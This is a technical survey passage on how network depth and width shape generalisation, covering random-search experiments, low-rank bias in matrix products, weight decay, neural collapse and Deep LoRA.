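### Wide factorisations forget the known entries

Matrix completion is simple enough to test the hypothesis by calculation. Suppose three entries of a 2×2 matrix of ones are known, and the model is a factorisation of depth two and width k, meaning the product of a 2×k matrix and a k×2 matrix. The entries of both factors are independent standard normal numbers, and dividing the product by √k keeps the typical size of its entries the same at every width.

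When k = 1, the product is a column times a row, so it has rank one. If its three known entries are close to 1, the hidden entry must be close to 1 too, so every draw that fits the data generalises.

At larger widths, each entry is a sum of k random terms divided by √k. By the central limit theorem, the four entries approach normal variables, and since they are uncorrelated, they also become independent. The known entries then don't help predict the hidden one. Among the draws that fit, the hidden entry is within 0.1 of the correct value only about 5% of the time, and its mean squared error is 2, twice the error of always predicting zero. At finite widths the entries remain slightly dependent, since the average product of the four is 1/k, whereas independence would make it zero.

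*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It compares the networks that Guess and Check accepts with random networks not checked against the data. As the width k grows, the probability of a low test error differs between the two groups by at most the order of 1/√k. A very wide factorisation that fits the data is therefore hardly more likely than an unchecked one to predict the unseen part of the matrix well.

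Gradient descent recovers low-rank matrices at large widths if the initial weights are small enough, so the volume hypothesis fails here and the recovery is due to the training method.

### Long random products are nearly rank one

Alexander and colleagues proved the opposite result for depth. If the true matrix has rank one, the probability that an accepted network fails to generalise is at most of the order of 1/d, where d is the depth.

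The reason is that a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. If each matrix is k×k with independent standard normal entries, multiplying a vector by one of them scales its length by a random factor, distributed like the length of a vector of k independent standard normal numbers. Multiplying a parallelogram scales its area by that factor times a second one, distributed like the length of such a vector with k − 1 entries. The second factor is smaller on average because the part of the second side that lies along the first adds no area.

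Over many layers, the largest singular value of the product grows like the length, and the product of the two largest grows like the area. The second singular value therefore falls further behind the first with each layer. Random matrix theory gives the average rate exactly:

| Width | Change in (second ÷ first singular value) per layer | Layers needed to reach 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 0.5 | 10 |
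| 5 | × 0.87 | 49 |
| 100 | × 0.995 | 1,360 |

The logarithm of this ratio behaves like a sum of d random terms. Its average falls in proportion to d, while its standard deviation grows only as √d. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the ratio is above a fixed threshold is therefore at most of order 1/d.

A product that is nearly rank one and also fits the data must be close to the true matrix, provided there are enough measurements to tell rank-one matrices apart. An accepted network can therefore fail only if its product is not close to rank one, which gives

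P(failure, given a fit) ≤ P(product not close to rank one) / P(fit).

The numerator is of order 1/d. If the product is rescaled to a fixed size, the denominator does not shrink to zero as layers are added, because the leading singular vectors still point in random directions and some of those directions fit the data.

Depth can thus produce a preference for low rank without any training. This mechanism differs from the uneven growth of singular values under gradient descent, and experiments by Kerekes and colleagues suggest that it contributes little to what gradient descent learns.

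Alexander and colleagues also ran Guess and Check on 5×5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, at depths up to ten. Such a matrix has nine degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements can be enough to determine it, even though they leave ten of the 25 dimensions unobserved. Generalisation got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems imply. With five units in each hidden layer, the second singular value of a depth-ten product is typically still about a quarter of the first, so the benefit of depth appears well before the products are nearly rank one.

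The depth theorem covers only factorisations without activation functions, and it depends on the target having rank one. One theorem takes its limit at fixed depth and the other at fixed width, and they assume different distributions for the random weights, so they do not establish what happens when depth and width grow together. The table suggests that the number of layers would have to grow faster than the width for the product to approach rank one.

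### Tests on small image classifiers

The volume hypothesis first attracted attention through experiments on nonlinear networks. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers without gradients, using Guess and Check and a search method that tries changes to the weights. Each classifier learned to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 from 2 to 32 training examples. The network was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional design, with more than 10,000 parameters. These methods reached a test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not necessary for generalisation.

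In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for a network of this kind. This makes the outputs so large that the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as every training example is classified correctly, and training effectively stops there.

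With 16 training examples and this initialisation, stochastic gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy at telling zeros from sevens, and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. A standard initialisation raised gradient descent's accuracy to 96.3%. It did not improve Guess and Check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases changes the size of the outputs but not which class has the larger output.

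Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had accepted. These networks fitted the data perfectly and had an average test accuracy of 82.5%, which further training raised to 95%. Solutions as good as those gradient descent finds must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, at least with so few examples.

Chiang and colleagues had also reported that random networks generalise better as they get wider. They grouped networks by loss, which they calculated after dividing each network's outputs by the product of the norms of its weight matrices. This product depends on the shape of the network as well as on the function it computes. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope they measured at the training and test images, and found that wider random networks generalised worse at a given loss. The plain average over all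 accepted networks, which needs no such adjustment, hardly changed with width.

The main experiments used this plain average for three designs: LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. For LeNet on MNIST, varying the width gave networks with between 269 and 43,746 parameters. Wider networks generalised better after gradient descent, but the accuracy of random networks stayed about the same, apart from a small improvement among the narrowest networks on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fits the data also changed little. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore came from gradient descent, which also found boundaries with larger margins in wider networks.

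The narrowest networks were large enough to represent a good classifier. When Peleg and Hein trained them on 400 examples, the networks generalised much better and still fitted the data perfectly. With smaller training sets, gradient descent did not find the weights for one.

Depth had the opposite effect. Increasing the number of weight layers from two to five made random networks consistently worse, and networks trained by gradient descent either did not improve or also got worse. Because both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and they expect the effect to change with more data.

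The depth comparison changed the number of parameters as well as the depth. Peleg and Hein removed the largest remaining layer each time, so the LeNet for MNIST shrank from 4,753 parameters to 198. But parameter count alone probably does not explain the result, because a much larger increase in parameters through width had almost no effect on random networks.

The matrix results suggest another possible reason. Random ReLU layers make different inputs look more alike, much as multiplying random matrices pushes the product towards rank one. In very wide networks without biases, the function κ₁ from the kernel calculation gives the similarity of two inputs after each layer. Two inputs at right angles start with a similarity of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.68 after four. Random weights are then less likely to separate the two classes. This kind of tendency helps when the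 target is a rank-one matrix, but it may not help with images of digits.

### Counting networks with binary weights

Guess and Check becomes too slow beyond a few dozen examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoids this limit by estimating how many networks of each kind exist, in models whose weights can only be 1 or −1. The base model has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings.

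They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm moves through the weight space by flipping a few signs at a time, and accepts a move from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)),

using its current estimate of g. After each step, it raises the estimate for the combination it has reached, which makes a return less likely. The increases get smaller as the run goes on. Once the algorithm visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are nearly proportional to the true numbers. The longest run took 645 hours.

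A network drawn at random from those that fit the training data perfectly would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the most common one, because the number of such networks falls steeply on either side of it. The table compares the most common accuracy with the average result of full-batch gradient training, in per cent. The deeper model has one more convolutional layer than the base model, and the wider model has twice as many units in its fully connected hidden layer.

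| Dataset, training examples | Random: base | Random: deeper | Random: wider | Gradient: base | Gradient: deeper | Gradient: wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 30.9 | 58.7 | 55.2 | 59.5 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 68.7 | 83.2 | 78.8 | 84.1 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 | 32.4 | 33.4 | 58.8 | 53.6 | 61.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 76.5 | 72.8 | 77.5 |
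| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 68.1 | 76.4 | 71.0 | 79.6 |

Greater width helped random networks in five of the six cases, by up to 2.4 points, and made almost no difference in the sixth. The extra layer helped in three cases and hurt in three. With gradient training, the wider model always had the highest average and the deeper model the lowest, though many of these differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

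Random networks always did worse than trained ones, but the gap narrowed from 21–30 points with 30 examples to 5–14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues think this may reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang, who used larger training sets and found that, in many of their models, the typical network with a low training loss generalised at least as well as a trained one. The volume hypothesis may therefore describe learning poorly when there are few examples but better when there are many.

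The disagreement about width and depth is harder to resolve because the designs differ in several ways. Peleg and Hein used continuous weights, two classes and at most a few dozen examples in most tests, while Pakman and colleagues used binary weights, ten classes and up to 600 examples. In the binary networks, the extra layer added only 324 weights, or 0.4%, whereas doubling the width of the hidden layer doubled the total number of weights. The binary experiment therefore tests the effect of an extra layer at nearly equal size, but it cannot separate the effect of width from that of size. Pakman and colleagues attribute the different results to the particular networks and datasets.

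### Why simple functions occupy more volume

Random networks with thousands of parameters can generalise because many different weight settings compute the same simple function. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) used this redundancy to prove a generalisation guarantee. They assume that a small network, the teacher, produces the correct labels. Let p be the probability that a larger network with random weights computes exactly the same function as the teacher.

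Guess and Check needs on average at most 1/p draws, since a copy of the teacher always fits the data. In effect it chooses from a list of about 1/p candidates that existed before anyone looked at the data. A candidate with a test error above ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so with enough examples it is unlikely that any bad candidate on the list passes. The exact condition for a test error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

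n > (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε.

The next step is to show that p is not too small. Suppose that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and that the networks have depth two and no biases. A wide network computes the same function as the teacher if some of its hidden units have the same weights as the teacher's units and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any of the Q values, so many settings of the weights give the teacher's function.

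For example, suppose the teacher has ten inputs and five hidden units, the random network has 1,000 hidden units, and each weight takes one of 16 values. Copying the teacher fixes 50 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones, so p is at least 16^(−1,050). For a test error below 10% with 95% probability, the formula requires about 29,000 examples. A standard bound that counts all 11,000 weights would require about 305,000.

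In deeper networks, every unit that copies a teacher unit must give zero weight to all the surplus units in the layer below. With teacher width w, network width W and L layers, copying the teacher fixes roughly wWL of the W²L weights. If each unit also has its own adjustable scale factor, setting that factor to zero switches off a surplus unit, and the number of fixed values falls to about (w² + 2W)L. For ten layers with w = 10 and W = 1,000, excluding the input and output layers, the network has 10 million weights, and copying the teacher fixes about 100,000 values without scale factors or 21,000 with them.

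The teacher in this theorem has the same depth as the random network, so depth separations matter even for random search. If only deep networks can represent a target narrowly, its teacher is much smaller in a deep architecture than in a shallow one. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that this may be another reason why deep architectures are useful. Nobody knows how small the teachers for real tasks are. ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, has an error of about 25% on ImageNet. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match that error if a teacher with 5% of the network's width, or about 159,000 parameters, could label the images correctly.

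### A rate that grows with both depth and width

With continuous weights, the probability of copying a teacher exactly is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, therefore count approximate copies, in which every weight can vary within a small range. They consider a large ReLU network of width W with D hidden layers, and choose its weights uniformly from all the settings within fixed limits that fit the data to a given precision. If a network of width w with d hidden layers explains the data, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most of the order of

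wdWD / n,

up to logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. A prediction is wrong if it misses the target by more than the chosen precision.

The factor wWD comes from the same counting as before. The extra d appears because a small error in one layer can grow in every later layer. To keep the output accurate, the permitted range of each weight may have to shrink exponentially with d, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that range. Some deep networks amplify errors much less, and for them a logarithmic factor can replace d.

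The VC-dimension of the large network grows roughly as parameters times depth, or W²D². Madhow and Wang's rate replaces one factor of WD with wd. If the large network has width W = 100 and depth D = 10, and the small one has width w = 5 and depth d = 3, the leading term falls from a million to 15,000. The theorem applies to every small network that explains the data, so the one that gives the best rate determines the result, even though the random search doesn't use any information about it.

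The guarantee can still hold when some labels are wrong. If m of the n labels are wrong, the rate becomes W(wD + m)d/n. For each wrong label, the proof adds a few units to the small network to produce a narrow spike at that point, so a fairly small network still fits all the labels. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at about that fraction times W. For W = 100, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a hundred is wrong.

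Madhow and Wang's rate is an upper limit on the error, and doubling either W or D doubles it. At a fixed parameter count, the limit is lower for wider, shallower networks. For example, a network with W = 200 and D = 10 has about as many parameters as one with W = 100 and D = 40, but WD is 2,000 for the first and 4,000 for the second. The rate does not show whether depth or width is better, because each network's actual error may be far below its limit, and the actual errors could be in the opposite order.

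The rate also does not conflict with the matrix theorems, in which width harms generalisation and depth helps it. Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed while the network grows, whereas a bound like Madhow and Wang's is informative only when n is large compared with wdWD. With 15 measurements, or the few dozen images in Peleg and Hein's main tests, such a bound would exceed 1 for almost any network and so rule nothing out.

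## Extra linear layers, which add depth but no expressivity

Adding layers to a ReLU network normally changes both what the network can represent and how it trains. Replacing a weight matrix W with a product W₂W₁, with no activation function between the factors, changes only how it trains, provided the inner dimension is at least as large as the smaller dimension of W. The product can then equal any matrix of W's shape, and the factors can be multiplied back into one matrix after training. Any difference in test error must therefore come from which solution training reaches, as in matrix completion, although here the rest of the network keeps its ReLUs.

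### Accuracy on photographs

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, expanded a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers in this way. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and reported these test accuracies in per cent:

| Factors per expanded layer | Layers expanded | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
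|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| 2 | all | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| 4 | fully connected only | 87.3 | 59.7 |
| 4 | convolutional only | 89.1 | 61.3 |
| 4 | all | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 | fully connected only | 85.9 | 58.8 |
| 8 | all | 88.0 | 61.5 |

Accuracy varied by less than 0.3 points between runs. Four factors worked best overall. With eight factors the gains shrank, and on CIFAR-10 the network with expanded fully connected layers did worse than the original.

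The fully connected layers give the cleanest comparison. Huh and colleagues describe all these networks as functionally equivalent, but their appendix gives each expanded convolution only as many intermediate channels as input channels. This creates a bottleneck, because every convolution in this network has more outputs than inputs. One that goes from 64 to 128 channels would compute its 128 outputs from only 64 numbers at each position. Part of the convolutional gain may therefore come from reduced expressivity. But the bottleneck is the same with two factors as with four, and going from two to four in all layers still added 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, though nothing on CIFAR-10.

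On ImageNet, the gain shrank as the original network got deeper. Using two factors per layer raised accuracy from 57.3% to 59.1% for the eight-layer AlexNet, from 62.8% to 63.7% for ResNet10, and from 67.3% to 67.7% for ResNet18. For ResNet34 and deeper networks, the paper reports no noticeable improvement in one place and a loss in another.

To measure rank in a nonlinear network, Huh and colleagues recorded the last hidden layer's outputs for the test images, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs, and took the effective rank of the resulting matrix. They left out the final exponential, so a value of 2 on their scale is an effective rank of about 7.4. The expanded network had a lower rank on CIFAR-100 and overfitted less.

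Low rank may not fully explain the higher accuracy. Penalising the effective rank raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 0.2 points and penalising the nuclear norm raised it by 1.1, while using two factors per layer raised it by 4.2. Huh and colleagues suggest that the explicit penalties may not reproduce all the effects of the extra factors.

Huh and colleagues also tested whether the bias comes from the starting weights. On a regression task of rank 24, they gave shallow linear networks the same low-rank starting distribution as a 32-layer product. The shallow networks still ended at a higher rank than the deep ones. Depth also lowered the final rank under Adam and under a gradient-free evolutionary search. They conjecture that low-rank solutions fill a larger share of the weight space in deeper networks, which fits the theorem on long products of random matrices. This effect could act alongside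 the uneven growth of singular values under gradient descent.

### Weight decay on a product of matrices

The CIFAR networks in the table were trained without weight decay. Most practical training uses it, and its effect on a product of matrices can be described exactly.

Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Suppose that a single number σ is the product of two weights, a and b. Since

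a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab,

the sum of squares is at least 2σ, and it equals 2σ when a = b = √σ. Weight decay on the two factors therefore amounts to a penalty on σ itself, whereas weight decay on a single weight penalises σ².

The matrix version works the same way. Let W = ABᵀ have the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, and let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squared entries of A. Then

σ₁ + σ₂ + … = Tr(UᵀABᵀV) ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

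where the first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Choosing A = U√S and B = V√S turns both inequalities into equalities. The cheapest way to write W as a product of two factors thus costs exactly λ times its nuclear norm. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that under gradient flow with bounded weights, the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially. The pressure towards low rank therefore begins long before training converges.

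With L factors, the smallest sum of squares is

L (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …),

a formula that Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, use to study matrix completion. The sum in brackets is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm with exponent 2/L. As L grows, every nonzero singular value contributes nearly 1, so the sum approaches the rank. A singular value of 0.01 costs 0.0001 times as much as a singular value of 1 with one factor, 0.01 times as much with two, and 0.4 times as much with ten.

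Suppose the data call for singular values of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, the loss is half the squared error, and λ = 0.1. The penalised loss is lowest at these values:

| Factors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

With a single matrix, every singular value shrinks by the same proportion and the rank stays the same. With two factors, each singular value falls by 0.1, and any value smaller than that becomes zero. With three factors, every value below about 0.36 becomes zero, but the largest value hardly changes further.

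With three or more factors, the penalised loss can have several local minima with different ranks, and the zero matrix is always one of them. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a rank that is too high or too low. Wang and Jacot proved that stochastic gradient descent with small enough steps and weak enough weight decay can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, but not back. They acknowledge that this jump can take extremely long. In a 2×2 matrix completion problem, all five of their networks with four factors jumped within 5,000 steps, while none of the five with three factors did.

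### Functions that vary along few directions

Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers*, worked out what this penalty means for a nonlinear function, building on Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*. Their networks have depth L, but only one layer of ReLUs:

f(x) = aᵀ ReLU(W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁x + b) + c.

Weight decay on the L−1 factors of the product W = W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁ penalises the singular values of W raised to the power 2/(L−1). Each row of W holds the input weights of one hidden unit. If W has rank r, these rows lie in an r-dimensional space, and f stays constant when x moves perpendicular to it. A low-rank W therefore gives a function that varies along few directions, and Parkinson and colleagues call the number of these directions the function's index rank.

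Take three training examples, with output 0 at the origin and output 1 at both (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.94, 0.34). Up to rounding, both of these functions fit:

- |x₁| / 0.94, which varies along one direction
- ReLU(0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂) + ReLU(−0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂), which varies along two

On the new input (0, 1), the one-direction function predicts 0 and the two-direction function predicts 0.68. With two hidden units at depth two, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 4.26 for the one-direction function and 4.00 for the two-direction function. One extra linear layer changes these sums to 4.96 and 5.62, so the one-direction function now has the smaller sum. Parkinson and colleagues proved that the two-direction function is the unique fit with the smallest sum at depth two, and that the fit with the smallest sum approaches index rank one as depth grows.

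Their experiments used 20 input variables and targets that vary along one, two or five directions. They chose the depth and the strength of weight decay on separate validation data. Networks with extra linear layers needed fewer examples than networks of depth two to come close to the lowest possible error, and did better on inputs from twice the training range. Judging by their gradients, they also identified the relevant directions more accurately.

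As the number of samples grows, the improvement can be at most a constant factor, because depth-two networks can already learn such targets at the best possible rate. The result also does not carry over to ordinary ReLU layers. When Parkinson and colleagues added these instead of linear layers, the networks did not favour functions that vary in only a few directions, and they generalised no better.

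With too many linear layers, the function that fits the data with the smallest weights can be too simple. Parkinson and colleagues drew 32 examples from ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), which varies along two directions, and found a jagged function of one direction that also fits them. If the true function uses two hidden units, its sum of squared weights divided by the number of layers is 2 at every depth. For the jagged function, this figure is about 287.5 at depth two, but it falls to about 287.5^(2/L) at depth L, which is below 2 from depth 17 onwards. In their experiments, which used up to nine layers, training never produced a function that varied along too few directions.

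### Rank in networks with many ReLU layers

A network with ReLUs in every hidden layer has no single product matrix whose rank could serve as a measure. Jacot (2022) proposed two substitutes in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can compress its input to k numbers and then compute the output from those numbers alone.

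Jacot proved that as depth goes to infinity, the smallest sum of squared weights needed to represent a function, divided by the depth, ends up between these two ranks. The upper limit comes from a network in which the first few layers compress the input to k numbers, the last few compute the output, and all the layers between copy the k numbers unchanged. Each copying layer needs k weights of 1, so its squared weights sum to k, and in a very deep network the copying layers account for almost all of the total. Once the layers are wide enough, extra width does not reduce this smallest sum. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) gives similar bounds for infinitely deep residual networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it.

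Both ranks are at most one for any function with a single output, so we can't infer anything about index rank from Jacot's result. For functions with several outputs, the result implies a risk of learning a function whose rank is too low, which is rarely a problem in matrix completion. A matrix of too low a rank usually cannot fit the known entries, but a nonlinear function of rank one can fit any finite training set. It can project the inputs to distinct points on a line and then map the line to a curve through all the correct outputs. At extreme depth, the solution with the least penalised loss is therefore close to rank one even if the true function has a higher rank.

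With more data, this problem arises only at greater depths. A rank-one path has to twist more to fit the extra examples, which requires larger weights, while the weights needed to represent the true function stay the same size. Jacot argues that this leaves a range of intermediate depths at which the network recovers the true rank, and that the range widens as the training set grows.

### Neural collapse

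The sum of squared weights also matters in classification, even without weight decay. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the weights grow without limit, as they do under the exponential loss. In networks without biases, once the loss is low enough, gradient flow moves towards a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping the correct class's score at least 1 above every other score.

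*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes neural collapse, a pattern that classifiers often reach when training continues well past zero training error. The last hidden layer's activations for all the examples of a class converge to the class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible, so three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The output weights line up with the class means, and with K classes the classifier's scores have rank K − 1.

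Depth can favour a different arrangement. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth: From Neural Collapse to Softmax Codes*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the deep unconstrained feature model. This model treats the features of every training example as free parameters, as if the earlier layers could produce any features, and passes them through a series of linear layers. If the features are counted as one of the matrices, the penalty for a table of scores at depth L is again L times the sum of σ^(2/L).

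For ten classes with one example each, three arrangements that all give the correct class a lead of at least 1 are:

- neural collapse, with nine singular values of 1
- five pairs of classes, each pair at opposite ends of its own axis, with five singular values of 2
- a regular ten-sided polygon in a plane, with two singular values of about 26.2

The table gives the sum of squared weights per layer:

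| Depth | Neural collapse (rank 9) | Opposite pairs (rank 5) | Polygon (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

Garrod and colleagues proved that collapse is no longer the best solution at depth three with six or more classes, or at greater depths with four or more classes, although it remains a local optimum. As depth goes to infinity, the polygon is the best of the solutions that meet certain symmetry conditions.

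If the overall size of the scores is fixed instead of the size of the weights, collapse has the widest margin, 1.5 times that of the pairs and 12 times that of the polygon. The low-rank arrangements do better in deep networks because a product of many matrices produces larger scores from weights of the same size when it has fewer nonzero singular values. Larger scores make the classifier more confident but do not separate the classes better, so this bias could harm generalisation.

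Greater width tends to have the opposite effect. When a very wide network starts from random weights, its first training steps move its scores towards collapse, which can outweigh the tendency of large singular values to grow faster. Garrod and colleagues tested both effects on ResNet-20 with extra fully connected ReLU layers at the end. Adding more of these layers lowered the rank of the average scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while widening them generally raised it. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, lower rank tended to go with worse test performance, though there were exceptions. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data went with worse test performance.

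### Fine-tuning with three factors

A low-rank bias should help most when the required change is simple and examples are scarce, as is often the case when fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset. The standard method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each trained weight matrix and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices with inner dimension r. Deep LoRA, developed by Yaras and colleagues, uses a product of three matrices instead. It trains only 3r² more parameters than LoRA for each adapted matrix, or 192 more when r = 8.

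They compared the methods on BERT, an early transformer language model, with 72 adapted matrices. For each task in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, they drew 1,024 training examples and repeated the test ten times. Deep LoRA scored higher on all eight tasks, by 2.8 points on average. Much of that average came from a 9.0-point gain on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. The average gain on the other seven tasks was 1.9 points.

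On STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are in meaning, Deep LoRA did better than LoRA with 16, 64 and 256 examples, and its lead was largest with 16. After training on 256 examples, every LoRA update had the full rank of 8. Most Deep LoRA updates had ranks between 0 and 4, and the majority had rank 0, so those matrices had not changed. With 16 examples, LoRA overfitted badly as r increased, but Deep LoRA did not.

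The comparison does not isolate depth completely, because Deep LoRA also uses the first gradient to choose its starting subspace and trains the outer factors with smaller steps than the inner ones.

### Targets of high rank

As in matrix completion, a bias towards low rank harms generalisation when the target has high rank. Huh and colleagues trained linear networks of different depths on regression tasks of rank 4, 16 and 30. As depth increased, test error fell on the rank-4 task but rose on the rank-30 task, although every network could represent the target exactly.

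Very deep networks sometimes failed even to fit the training data. Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 64 to learn linear functions from 128 examples. Shallow networks reached zero training loss, but the loss of deeper ones grew with depth and with the rank of the target. They tried ten step sizes for each network and used no weight decay. Even so, the failure could be due to difficulty in optimisation rather than a bias towards low rank.

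Residual connections may limit the harm. In linear networks with them, the effective rank stopped falling after about eight layers, while in plain networks it kept falling. Huh and colleagues suggest this may be one reason residual networks can be so deep.

Transformers by design have attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others, that multiply a "key" matrix directly by a "query" matrix. Weight decay therefore penalises the nuclear norm of the product. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this penalty lowered the product's rank and could damage language models, and that a separate weight-decay setting for the attention layers helped. The damage depends on the strength of the penalty. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a 2026 study of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, found that the default weight decay left the attention products close to full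 rank. Stronger weight decay lowered their rank and made the models easier to adapt to new tasks, possibly because of the lower rank, the study suggests.

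## Image and language models of equal size

Most image and language models in practical use combine nonlinear layers with normalisation and residual connections, and few theorems about depth cover that combination. Most of what researchers know about trading depth for width in such models comes from experiments.

### Scaling image networks

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, enlarged convolutional image classifiers by adding layers, widening layers and using higher-resolution images. Each change raised accuracy on ImageNet, but accuracy levelled off at around 80% when only one was used. An earlier ResNet with about 1,000 layers had been no more accurate than one with 101.

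Tan and Le therefore increased all three together. The number of operations in a convolutional network is proportional to the depth, the square of the width and the square of the resolution. They looked for multipliers that would roughly double it, and a small search on their smallest network gave 1.2 for depth, 1.1 for width and 1.15 for resolution:

1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.92.

Repeating the same step produced a family of larger networks. The first step raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.1%. The largest network reached 84.3%, matching the best earlier result with less than an eighth of the parameters.

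Part of that saving came from the starting design, which Tan and Le had found by automated search. But scaling depth, width and resolution together also beat scaling any one of them on two older designs, MobileNet and ResNet. The experiments don't separate the effect of depth from that of width, because the resolution changed as well. Larger images favour more layers, since each convolution combines only nearby positions.

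### Depth beyond a perfect fit

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, studied networks that fit their training images perfectly, unlike EfficientNets and similar networks. They trained ResNets with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, half the usual training set, for 500 passes. They kept the width fixed as they increased the depth, so the deeper networks had more parameters. With 16, 32 or 64 channels in the first stage, the test loss first fell and then rose as depth increased.

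Nichani and colleagues attribute the rise in test loss to excess capacity. They found that enlarging the filters, which adds parameters but no layers, also raised the test loss. But capacity can't fully explain the rise, because widening the networks added parameters and lowered the test loss. Difficulty in training can't explain it, because the deep networks reached almost zero training loss.

The same pattern appeared in convolutional tangent kernels, for which Bietti and Bach had left the effect of depth as an open question. With 500 training photographs of planes and trucks, adding layers improved results up to a certain depth and then made them worse.

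A simplified kernel shows how this can happen. Take images that are a single row of pixels, filters three pixels wide and no activation functions. The kernel then compares two images x and x′ by computing xᵀΘx′, where the entry Θᵢⱼ is the weight on the product of pixel i in one image and pixel j in the other. Up to a constant factor, each extra layer replaces Θᵢⱼ with

Θᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁ + Θᵢⱼ + Θᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁,

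counting entries outside the matrix as zero. If the network averages over all positions at the end, every entry of Θ starts at 1, and the kernel depends only on the total brightness of each image. Further layers shrink the entries away from the main diagonal relative to those on it, because shorter diagonals lose more at their ends. With four pixels, each layer eventually reduces the relative weight on neighbouring pixels by 8% and the weight on the two end pixels by 62%. At infinite depth only the main diagonal remains, so the kernel compares the images pixel by pixel and ignores how neighbouring pixels relate.

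An intermediate depth works best for images. On MNIST, the test loss of this kernel was lowest near the depth at which Θ best matched the target. The effect of depth depends on how the filters handle the edges of the image. If the filters wrap around from one edge to the other, depth does not change the kernel.

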